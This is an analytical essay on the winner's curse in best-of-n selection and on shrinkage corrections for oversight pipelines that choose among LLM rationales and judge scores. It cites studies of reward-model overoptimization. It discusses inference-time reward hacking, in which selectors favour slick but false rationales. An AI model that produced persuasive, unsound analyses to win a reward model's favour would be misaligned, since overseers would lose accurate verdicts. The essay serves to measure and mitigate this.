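Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe the decline as a winner's curse in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so it keeps rising, keeps falling, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

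That would let one find the best $n$ by stopping at the first decline, but the theorem as stated is too general because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose that one analysis in 10,000 in the earlier example is superb and gets the highest score of all. Reliability then rises, falls as slick analyses are chosen more often, and rises again once the set is large enough to contain a superb one. Gui and colleagues give a version that holds, in which the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than $Q$. The curve has a single peak if reliability rises with rank up to some point and then falls.

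### How a small average error becomes a large one

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove an upper bound on how far best-of-$N$ can fall short of a good reference method, assuming that the scores and the true rewards both have a fixed range. The bound has two parts. One shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other is $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, which grows with $N$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers.

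The second part grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to $N$ times as likely, so the average squared error can become up to $N$ times as large. In the example with slick analyses, 1% of the rationales have an error of 0.8 and the rest have none, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.08. With 64 samples, the limit $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ is 0.64. The overstatement in the table is 0.38, which is below that limit but far above 0.08. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall grows at about this rate.

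Their experiments show that choosing from many samples needn't make the answer worse. They had a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school mathematics questions from the GSM8K test, and used each of four reward models to pick one of 8,192 answers. With the smallest reward model, OASST, accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection. With the other three, it was 4%, 12% and 13% higher. Those three didn't reduce accuracy on two harder tests either.

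*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports larger losses when choosing among up to 512 answers. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters wrote the answers, and the main reward model was again OASST, which has 1.4 billion. The severe declines in the two papers therefore come largely from one weak reward model. Kwa and colleagues also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, apparently the same one. Its scores for random text looked light-tailed, so finding light tails this way doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe from overoptimization.

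Gui and colleagues tested a broader range, using public sets of 32 answers per question that covered five tasks, four answer-writing language models and many reward models. Declines were rare and occurred only in writing code. In a second experiment, with up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, they found no clear decline when the reward model was given both the question and the answer. When they removed the question, one reward model did best with 4 answers and was 6 percentage points worse with 256.

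In other fields, even four samples can be too many. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) used best-of-n to choose a robot's movements. In every task where the robot succeeded at all, taking more than four samples did no better than taking four. As the number of samples grew, the predicted advantage of the chosen movement kept rising while the success rate collapsed.

### Ways to limit the search

The simplest remedy is to choose $n$ well. HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, requires a set of outputs with both the selector's scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to ranks and calculates the $n$ at which one more sample stops improving the average true reward. In the invented example, this would give about 12 rationales.

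HedgeTune requires the true rewards, and for rationales this could mean paying experts to grade them. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger but more expensive model instead, which helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistakes. The sample must also be large enough to include the rare failures. If 1% of analyses are slick, a sample of 100 graded analyses will contain none of them 37% of the time. Measured reliability would then rise with every rank, and HedgeTune would not identify a point at which to stop.

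Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. They fit two bell curves to the scores, assume that the one with the higher average belongs to the correct answers, and stop sampling early if the other is wide enough for its top scores to overtake those of the first. The assumption fails when the wrong answers score higher on average, and the rule can't detect this.

Another approach is to keep all the samples but put less weight on the very top score. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues recommend as a hedge, draws one output at random with probability

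$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is a random pick, and with a very large $\lambda$ it is ordinary best-of-n. In the example, with $\lambda = 10$ and a very large number of rationales, it would select a good analysis 86% of the time, for a reliability of 0.71. Ordinary best-of-n would nearly always choose a slick one. Good analyses score almost as high as slick ones and are 20 times as common, so even a slight softening makes a good one the more likely choice. If slick analyses were as common as good ones, softening would help much less.

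Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which draws an output in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives a good analysis 94% of the time and a reliability of 0.76. Their guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows, and it is better than any guarantee for best-of-n in general. Ignoring constants, a reward model error of 0.001 leads to a shortfall of 0.001 instead of 0.01. In the experiments with 8,192 answers, the method changed the 5.6% loss on GSM8K to a 0.9% gain, but with the stronger reward models it was often no better than best-of-n. Someone must also set how cautious it is, and Huang and colleagues report its results for the best setting.

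*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the level of caution for each prompt by estimating how heavy the tail of that prompt's scores is. This requires no labels, but you can't tell from the scores alone whether the highest ones are accurate.

Yu and colleagues argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. Their method, caution, lowers each answer's score by an estimate of how unfamiliar the answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so its prediction error serves as the penalty. In one case, a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry ranked first out of 1,000 by reward alone, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

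The next table gives accuracy when selecting from 512 answers. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K.

| Test | Reward only | Reward with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best. This is an impressive result for the penalty, but it also shows that the reward model contributed little on those tests. The penalty would help less with a stronger reward model.

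Penalizing unfamiliar text could lead to worse rationales being chosen. Most code reviews deal with common faults, so an analysis that finds a rare one may look unusual. The penalty might then favor a familiar remark about clear variable names over the discovery that a request for zero lines returns the whole file. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### From answers to rationales

The experiments above select among answers, often hundreds or thousands of them, whereas pipelines that select rationales typically use 8 to 64. The formula for the winner's reliability still applies, because it requires only independent draws for each case and a score for each draw. Gui and colleagues use it to show that a flaw affecting only the top share $\delta$ of scores can change the winner's reliability by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$, where $n$ is the number of draws. For the top 1%, this limit is 0.08 with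 8 rationales, 0.47 with 64 and 0.99 with 512.

Small samples therefore protect against highly scored but false rationales only if such rationales are rare. If one in five is like this, a set of eight contains at least one 83% of the time. How common they are is an empirical question that the experiments with answers can't settle.

One conjecture is that rationales are worse in this respect, because a rationale argues that its own verdict is right, and a selector that can't check its claims may reward invented evidence. Another is that they are better, because a developer can train the selector on rationales from the same model, and with only 8 samples the winner is seldom very different from what the selector saw in training.

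The analysis by Yano and colleagues implies that when only two verdicts are possible, the winning verdict on any one case settles on the one with the highest-scoring possible rationale as $n$ grows. Accuracy over many cases therefore approaches the share of cases in which that verdict is correct. Suppose a single rationale gives the correct verdict 75% of the time, but the highest-scoring possible rationale supports the correct verdict in only 70% of cases. Enough sampling would then lower accuracy to 70%, even if accuracy rose at first.

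The few results with written analyses are mildly encouraging. In the DeepSeek-GRM tests, the top critique of 32 was on average more accurate than a random one. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested four reasoning models on finding the first mistake in mathematical solutions. A majority vote over eight analyses improved all four models by 2 to 21 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy. But a vote doesn't pick the highest-scoring analysis, so this result supports sampling more rationales but doesn't show whether selecting the top one helps.

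A pipeline can also search many more verdicts than the number of rationales per answer suggests. If it writes 16 answers, keeps the most favorable of eight rationales for each, and then chooses the answer with the highest verdict, it has picked the highest of 128 verdicts. Training is a much more extensive search, since the model learns over many rounds to write answers that get favorable verdicts.

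*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied such training on creative writing, with judges of up to 14 billion parameters. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that didn't, but that ranking often reversed when the researchers used the judges to train a writing model. Those judges didn't select among several rationales, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of selection. But it means that a gain in accuracy on a fixed benchmark, which most papers on selecting rationales report, may not last once another model is training against the verdicts.

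## How can the winning score be shrunk to a fair estimate?

Limiting the search can stop a pipeline from choosing badly, but the winner's score will still tend to be too high. In the essay example, only a fifth of the prize essay's lead was real, so its mark of 7.97 should drop to 6.39. This correction is called shrinkage, and it moves a noisy estimate towards a typical value, moving it further the noisier it is.

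### Choosing by the adjusted estimate

Smith and Winkler propose a general version of this correction:

1. Describe how the true values vary from option to option. This description is the prior.
2. Describe how far an estimate tends to miss the true value.
3. Once the estimates are in, use Bayes' rule to work out what they imply about each option's true value. The average of that updated distribution is the posterior mean.
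4. Choose the option with the highest posterior mean, and report that number instead of the original estimate.

In the two-level normal model, with a prior mean $m$, a spread $t$ in true reliability and noise $e_i$ in the score of rationale $i$, the posterior mean is

$$\hat q_i = m + \frac{t^2}{t^2+e_i^2}\,(s_i - m).$$

If every score is equally noisy, all the scores shrink by the same fraction. They move closer together but keep their order, so the same rationale wins with a different score. Shrinking therefore makes no difference to a pipeline that uses the winner's verdict as a training reward, but it can change whether the winner passes a gate.

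In the log-file patch example, rationale 6 scored 0.8 and passed the threshold of 0.7. If earlier analyses had an average reliability of 0.3 and two thirds of the variance in the selector's scores was real, shrinkage lowers that score to 0.63 and the rationale goes to a person. This is the right result, because the expert graded it 0.6. Shrinkage also lowers rationale 2 from 0.6 to 0.5, although the expert gave it 0.9. The method is right on average over many rationales but can easily be wrong about a single one.

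Shrinkage can change which rationale wins when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the rationales' true reliability, on a scale from 1 to 10, has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The selector scores rationale A once, with noise that has a standard deviation of 2. It scores rationale B 16 times, and averaging those independent scores cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.5.

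| | Rationale A | Rationale B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 8 |
| Noise | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share of the lead that survives | 20% | 80% |
| Posterior mean | 6.6 | 7.6 |

A has the higher score, but after the adjustment, B's estimate is a full point above A's. The same adjustment would have solved the gold coin problem, where nine boxes were badly labeled and one was labeled accurately.

Some selectors count passes instead of giving a mark. A pipeline might check four claims in each rationale and record how many hold up. A rationale that passes 4 of 4 has a raw score of 100%, but four checks are few, and nobody should expect it to pass every future check. A common prior for pass rates is the Beta distribution. Beta(6,4) has a mean of 0.6 and carries as much weight as ten earlier checks, six of them passed. After $k$ passes in $n$ new checks, the posterior mean is

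$$\frac{6+k}{10+n},$$

so the perfect record is worth $10/14$, or 0.71. A rationale that passed 18 of 20 checks has a lower raw score, 90%, but a higher posterior mean, 0.80.

Perfect scores are also common. Under the Beta(6,4) prior, a random rationale passes all four checks 18% of the time, so at least one of eight independent rationales does so 79% of the time. Most winners would therefore have a score of 1, but their true pass rates would average 0.71.

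### Why the adjusted estimate survives selection

Let $k$ be the rationale with the highest posterior mean. Its average overstatement is

$$E[\hat q_k - q_k] = E\big[\hat q_k - E[q_k \mid s_1,\dots,s_n]\big] = E[\hat q_k - \hat q_k] = 0.$$

The first step averages over the true values while holding all the scores fixed. As with calibration, winning adds no information once all the scores are known. The second step is the definition of the posterior mean.

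Smith and Winkler didn't explicitly address whether shrinkage also improves the choices. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a short proof that choosing by posterior mean is, on average, at least as good as choosing by raw score. Let $k$ be the rationale with the highest posterior mean and $j$ the one with the highest raw score. Given the scores, their expected true values are $\hat q_k$ and $\hat q_j$, and $\hat q_k \ge \hat q_j$ because $k$ has the highest posterior mean.

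This result depends on the true values actually following the prior, because the proof averages over values that do. Suppose an analyst uses an extremely wide prior, which hardly shrinks anything and leaves the posterior means almost equal to the raw scores. If the options truly differ as much as that prior implies, noise seldom decides the winner and there is little to correct. But if the analyst only assumed that they differ that much, the curse remains in the posterior means.

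The examiner example shows how much error a wrong prior causes. True marks have a spread of 0.5, and the highest-scoring of 16 essays has a true mark of 6.39 on average.

| Spread the examiner assumes | Reported value of the winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 7.97 | +1.58 |
| 1.0 | 6.99 | +0.59 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 6.39 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6.12 | −0.28 |

Shrinking the score still removes more than 60% of the overstatement when the prior's assumed spread is twice the real one, and overcorrects slightly when it is half the real one. So even a rough prior is much better than none, at least when its mean is right.

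The best correction also depends on how the score will be used. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct the results of randomized experiments, finds that different methods are needed for reducing each of two versions of the winner's curse and for reducing regret. A pipeline with a gate mostly needs a fair estimate of the score, while one that trains on verdicts mostly needs to choose well.

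### When every rationale is about the same verdict

Multiplying the winning score's lead by $h^2$ gives the posterior mean only if the other scores carry no information about the winner's true value. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction with online experiments at Meta. If a team tests many different product changes and launches the ones that look good, the posterior for each launched change needs no further correction, but the posterior does need correction if the team tests one change many times and uses only the tests that passed.

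Eight rationales about whether a patch works are like eight tests of one change. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example with eight readings, and patches have an average quality of 6, the prior counts as much as one score. The right estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{6 + s_1 + \dots + s_8}{9}.$$

Suppose two patches each have a highest score of 9, but the other seven scores average 6 for the first patch and 8 for the second.

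| Method | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Report the highest score | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Shrink the highest score as if it were the only one | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Shrink it, allowing for its being the highest of eight | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Use all eight scores | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The third method is fair on average over all patches whose highest score is 9. It can't distinguish the two patches, because they differ only in the scores that the pipeline threw away. Correlated errors require more shrinkage. With the correlation of 0.72 that Zhang and Martinez measured for one model, the estimates from all eight scores would be about 6.2 and 7.2.

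Soundness is a mixed case, since each rationale has its own true value but the scores may share an error. Hu and Tang derive the posterior mean for this situation. In the notation used here, with $\bar s$ for the average of the $n$ scores and $e_c$ for the typical size of the shared error, it is

$$\hat q_i = m + \frac{t^2}{t^2+e^2}\,(s_i - \bar s) + \frac{t^2}{t^2+e^2+n e_c^2}\,(\bar s - m).$$

The formula shrinks the two parts of a rationale's lead by different amounts. Its lead over the other rationales shrinks by the usual factor, because the error they share cancels in that comparison. The group's lead over the prior mean shrinks by more, because the selector may simply have scored them all too high.

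Suppose the prior mean is 6, all three standard deviations are 1, and eight rationales have an average score of 7, with the winner scoring 9. The fair estimate for the winner is the prior mean, plus half of the winner's 2-point lead over the group average, plus a tenth of the group average's 1-point lead over the prior mean, which comes to 7.1. Without the shared error, the estimate would be 7.5.

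### Estimating the prior from data

A developer who doesn't know $m$, $t$ and $e$ can estimate them from earlier cases, an approach that statisticians call empirical Bayes. For a selector of rationales it could go like this:

1. Have the selector score several hundred rationales twice, in separate runs. The difference between two scores of the same text contains the noise twice, so half the variance of those differences estimates $e^2$.
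2. Take the variance of the scores across all the rationales and subtract $e^2$. What is left estimates $t^2$.
3. Have experts grade a random sample, and use their average grade as $m$. The selector's own average would hide any general leniency.

The examiner's marks have a variance of 1.25 across essays, and rereading gives a noise variance of 1. The remaining 0.25 comes from real differences, so $h^2$ is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, as before. The sample must include rationales that lost, because the winners' scores are inflated.

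In *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts by trial and error, changes to prompts had an average effect of 1.02% and a real spread of 1.88%, while the noise in a typical measurement was 3.05%. At that noise level, a fair estimate keeps only 28% of a change's measured lead over the average, so a measured improvement of 8% would shrink to about 2.9%. Adding up the winners' measured gains had given a total of 29.4%, which the paper describes as too optimistic.

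Subtracting one variance from another is unreliable in small samples. With only 16 essays, the variance of the marks would often fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1.7, so the estimate of $t^2$ could be negative or nearly three times too large, even with the noise known exactly. Hierarchical Bayesian models treat $m$ and $t$ as uncertain too. Gelman notes that he and two colleagues examined this approach at about the same time as Smith and Winkler. In Smith and Winkler's version, estimates shrink towards a value between the prior mean and the average of the current estimates.

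Rereading has a more serious flaw for rationales. It measures only scoring noise, so step 2 counts persuasive errors as real quality. Suppose soundness accounts for 50% of the variance in scores, persuasive style for 40% and scoring noise for 10%. An estimate based on rereading would treat 90% of a rationale's lead over the mean as real, so a rationale 2 points above the mean would keep 1.8 points when it should keep only 1.

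With enough expert grades, we can estimate how much to shrink the winning score. If we plot the grades against the selector's scores and fit a straight line, the slope is the share of a lead to keep, whatever kind of error caused the rest. In this example, it would be 0.5. Random mistakes by the experts make the slope less precise but don't bias it.

Even a perfectly estimated line can miss the errors that matter most. In the earlier example, slick analyses scored 0.9 and had a reliability of 0.1, but made up only 1% of the total. The best line through all the cases lowers their score from 0.9 to 0.85, and they still win. The true posterior mean at a score of 0.9 is 0.1, so a curve that followed the data closely would put them last. Learning that curve requires enough graded slick analyses to detect the drop, but a random sample of 500 would contain about five.

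### A test on models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang provide the most detailed evidence on shrinkage with language models, although their candidates were instructions and not rationales.

Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The software scored these on a fixed set of selection questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Another 600 questions per task, not used for selection, measured how good the instructions really were.

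Most rewrites made the instruction worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, so a new version's higher score is often just luck.

Shrinkage worked well for correcting the lead of a round's winner over the other rewrites. Hu and Tang estimated the noise from the questions on which the rewrites gave different results, subtracted it from the spread in measured scores, and used the result to shrink the winners' leads, all without the held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the average lead was 5.0 points away from the held-out result before shrinkage and within 0.6 points after it. These are averages, and the estimated share from a single run was imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. The runs used for this check had also picked their instructions with 256 questions, so the check didn't fully test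 how loops with 16 questions behave.

Hu and Tang then ran a study with a design fixed in advance, using two small Qwen2.5 models and eight runs per condition. The final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on GSM8K.

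A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem. When it started from an already competent instruction, loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. For the prompt optimizer GEPA, also with 16 questions, validation scores implied a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77, but the real gain was 1.2.

**Better estimates, no better runs.** If most changes are harmful, shrinkage should affect whether to accept the winner at all. With a prior mean $\mu$ below zero and independent noise, the posterior mean is positive only if the measured gain exceeds

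$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{t^2}.$$

For later rewrites by the smaller model on TREC, the prior had a mean of −9.4 points and a spread of 7.1. If the noise is 8 points, which is plausible with 16 questions, a rewrite would need a measured gain of about 12 points before its shrunken estimate rose above zero. That is two extra correct answers, while greedy acceptance requires only one.

Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, with the prior taken from pilot runs, and it didn't help. With 16 questions, runs using the rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% range from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 better. Runs that chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could be chance. A conventional significance test was so strict that it accepted three rewrites in 32 runs, compared with 69 for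 greedy acceptance, and it missed most of the available gain on TREC.

One possible reason is that the loop reused the same questions every round. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat that score. Greedy acceptance may therefore become stricter without an added rule. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and say their data fit this explanation but don't establish it.

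A pipeline that selects rationales usually starts over with each new patch, so it has no incumbent whose score was inflated by luck. It more closely resembles a single decision on fresh questions, where the calibrated thresholds did improve decisions, mainly by accepting fewer changes. The failure over whole runs is more relevant to a coding model that trains for many rounds against one reward model.

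Hu and Tang also used shrinkage to correct a run's reported total gain after 19 rounds. The table gives the average error and the typical size of an error (root mean square), in percentage points.

| Selection questions | Average error as reported | Average error after shrinkage | Typical error as reported | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 | +0.7 | 15.5 | 10.7 |
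| 64 | +6.1 | −0.7 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 256 | +1.8 | −1.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

With 16 questions, shrinkage removed nearly all of the average bias, but the typical error was still larger than the average real gain of 6.2 points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the average. For greedy runs, the corrected gains ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, depending on the setting. With 256 questions, there was little bias to correct, and shrinkage made the estimates slightly worse.

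### Is the prior arbitrary?

Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Ben-Haim presents it in lecture notes, then raises the fair question of where the probability distributions come from. Christian Smith presses this question hardest, in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith had worked on cost-effectiveness models at GiveWell, which recommends charities.

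Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from David Chapman for a solution that looks simple but needs something people usually don't have. Here, they lack data on how well earlier estimates turned out. Without it, people assume that all outcomes are equally likely, or treat a hunch as a measured frequency. Smith objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Atheists asked for the probability that a god exists might say 10%, 1% or 0.001%, and a decision model's conclusions can change completely depending on which number is used.

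This objection is a good one when ranking charities with few measured results. Smith grants that the remedy may be excellent for anyone with plenty of past data on the estimates and the realized values, and a reward model can have such data. It may score thousands of patches a day, and developers can run tests or pay experts to find out which analyses were sound. The objection applies again when the model reviews work that experts can't grade, or when a new coding model starts writing patches unlike those in the old data.

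The prior matters more when the score is noisier. In the example with rationales A and B, suppose one developer believes the prior mean is 5 and another believes it is 7. They would shrink A's noisy score of 9 to 5.8 and 7.4 respectively, and B's precise score of 8 to 7.4 and 7.8, so they disagree much more about A. Both still choose B, and only a prior mean above about 7.7 would favor A. Reporting the result under several reasonable priors would show an overseer whether the disagreement affects the decision.

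Some shrinkage doesn't depend on a prior. Charles Stein found in the 1950s that when someone estimates three or more quantities with normal noise of known size, pulling the estimates towards a common point can lower the total squared error whatever the true values are. But the estimate of any single quantity can get worse, and in a pipeline that keeps one rationale, the error in that rationale's score matters most.

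### Hybrid shrinkage

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper on hybrid shrinkage, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior and arguably more so after selection. Their method makes shrinkage depend on how extreme a result is. With a prior mean of zero, ordinary shrinkage multiplies a measured effect $s$ by $t^2/(t^2+e^2)$. The hybrid method replaces $t^2$ with

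$$v = \frac{s^2+t^2}{4},$$

which grows with the effect. The next table shows the results when $t$ and $e$ are both 1.

| Measured effect | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Small effects shrink more than before, and very large ones hardly shrink at all, because a result ten times the size of the noise is unlikely to be luck and suggests instead that the prior was too narrow.

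In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, ordinary shrinkage was best when the prior was correct. When the true effects had heavy tails, it could be worse than no shrinkage, while the hybrid method performed better. They also tested both methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with using the first results unadjusted, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average distance from the repeat result by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%. The repeat results are also noisy, so no method could have reduced the distance to zero.

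Hybrid shrinkage would be risky to use on rationales. It leaves extreme results alone because the noise in a large randomized experiment follows a bell curve of known size, so an extreme result points to a real effect. A selector's errors may have heavy tails, and its highest scores may go to the slickest analyses, in which case the method would leave the most overstated scores largely uncorrected.

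### Errors that shrinkage can't see

Machine learning developers already use shrinkage when they regularize a model, which they commonly do by pulling its parameters towards zero unless the training data clearly support larger values. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives an example of a selector that is regularized and accurate but still needs further correction.

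Suppose refugees can go to city A or city B, and nearly everyone in the past data went to B. Their chance of finding work depends on a personal trait, such as experience, but not on the city. A model fitted to this data can hardly distinguish a trait that matters in both cities from one that matters only in B, and regularization makes it split the trait's effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then predicts that people with little experience would gain from going to A, where it estimates that experience matters less, but their real gain would be zero.

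The model is accurate on past data because few people in that data went to A. Training a second model on a separate sample to evaluate the plan doesn't help either, because the second model splits the credit in the same way. In a larger simulation with 43 locations, where no assignment could raise expected employment, the standard method estimated gains of around 60%.

This is consistent with the proof about posterior means, which requires a prior that matches the cases the pipeline chooses among. Regularization is designed to predict well on typical data and doesn't guarantee that match. A model that selects rationales could fail in the same way if it learned mostly from ordinary analyses and then had to judge unusual ones. To test the correction, developers would have to grade the winning rationales, because accuracy on a random sample is weak evidence of accuracy on the winners.

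Error that the scores share is even harder to correct. If the selector scores every case 0.1 too high, the developer can measure the error with a sample of expert grades and subtract it. If it scores 0.3 too high only on patches that mishandle negative numbers, the average over all cases hardly changes. The scores for such a patch may agree closely. Rereading would then suggest that they contain almost no noise, and a shrinkage factor estimated from rereading would leave them nearly unchanged.

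Hu and Tang's formula accounts for shared error through $e_c$, but only for its typical size. It makes the pipeline discount every group of high scores more heavily, including the groups that deserve them. Their own corrected gains were too high on some tasks and too low on others because reusing one set of questions shifted the measured effects of all the rewrites together, and shrinking the differences between rewrites couldn't undo that shift. For the log-file patch, running the function with a request for −3 lines would provide the missing evidence.

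## Which checks should an oversight pipeline add?

Running code and consulting experts both cost money, so developers have to decide which checks are worth paying for. The cheapest improvement may be to select a single rationale only when someone needs one.

### Pool for a verdict, select for a text

If the pipeline needs only a verdict, for example as a training reward, pooling the scores is the better default. The average of eight scores doesn't have the upward bias of the highest one, the individual errors partly cancel, and nobody has to build a selector. If a person will read the rationale, the pipeline has to select one, because texts can't be averaged. The score shown with it can still be the average of all eight.

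*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested averaging scores from repeated judgments on RewardBench 2, where each question has one right answer and three worse ones. In each judgment, a judge model wrote a short explanation for an answer and scored the answer from 1 to 10. The answer with the highest average score was chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 71.7% of the time with one judgment per answer and 81.5% with eight, at five times the cost. Three judgments gave about 70% of the gain.

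Part of that gain comes from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted every tie as a mistake, and averaging cut ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. If every tie was between the right answer and one other, breaking ties at random would get half of them right, and averaging would then raise accuracy only from about 82% to about 84%. They also switched off extended reasoning, so averaging may help less with judges that use it.

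A cheaper model can be a better use of money. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% with eight judgments and one added sentence about what to look for in each type of question, at 1.3 times the cost of a single judgment by GPT-5.4.

Averaging can reduce error only so far when the judgments share errors. In *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared real majority votes with the votes expected from independent judges. Independent judges would make fewer mistakes as the panel grew, but the real error rate stayed about level. On most questions, nearly all the judges were right or nearly all were wrong.

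Selection can beat a vote if the selector is accurate enough. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) directly compares the two methods, although for choosing answers rather than rationales. The comparison used 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions, and about 21% of the answers were right.

| Way of choosing from 32 answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
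| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of its verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Checker that looks only at the format | 21.3% |

Developers should test a selector before relying on it, and the test should have it rank rationales for the same answer. A general accuracy figure can mislead. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports results for 5,000 prompts with four answers each. A judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Choosing by the judge's score achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved.

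The judge also gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. In a test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible gain it captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. A selector could compare rationales this way. For eight rationales, a knockout tournament takes 7 comparisons and comparing every pair takes 28.

### When one rationale should override the rest

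Voting would accept the log-file patch, even though two of the eight analyses describe a bug that anyone can reproduce. The pipeline could keep the pooled verdict as the default and override it only when a single rationale gives evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested a rule like this for choosing among answers. For HotpotQA questions, which come with documents that contain the answer, the pipeline replaces the majority answer with the judge's choice only if the judge's choice appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer doesn't. If neither appears, the pipeline can use a corrected answer that does. For arithmetic questions from GSM8K, the pipeline uses the result of a separate, checked calculation when it has one, and the majority answer otherwise.

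| Test | Majority vote | Judge alone | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500 questions | 55.8% | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| HotpotQA, 300 questions | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| HotpotQA, 30 more questions | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |

The gains over a majority vote on the two larger tests were only 2.4 and 2.0 points, and the rule's lead over the judge on GSM8K could be chance. The case for the rule is clearer in the last row, where the judge alone did worse than the vote on 30 questions. The rule overrode the majority 8 times, gained two right answers and lost none. Thirty questions are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, and the judge was a small, 7-billion-parameter model.

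Exact matching has drawbacks. It rejects a correct answer in different words, and a phrase can appear in a document without answering the question.

Code review suits this approach better because the evidence can be a test. Rationale 2 could include a call that requests zero lines and state that the result should be empty. Software would run the call, get the whole file back, and let the rationale override the five favorable ones. Running a test for rationale 6 would show that its complaint about accented letters is false. A rationale can still be wrong about what the function is supposed to do, so a person may have to settle unusual cases.

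### Choose with one score, report another

A pipeline that does select can score the winner again and report only the new score. This is fresh scoring. Let $s'_{i^*}$ be the winner's new score. If the new score is unbiased and its error is independent of the scores used for choosing, then

$$E[s'_{i^*} - q_{i^*}] = 0,$$

because the new error had no influence on which rationale won. Unlike shrinkage, this doesn't require a prior.

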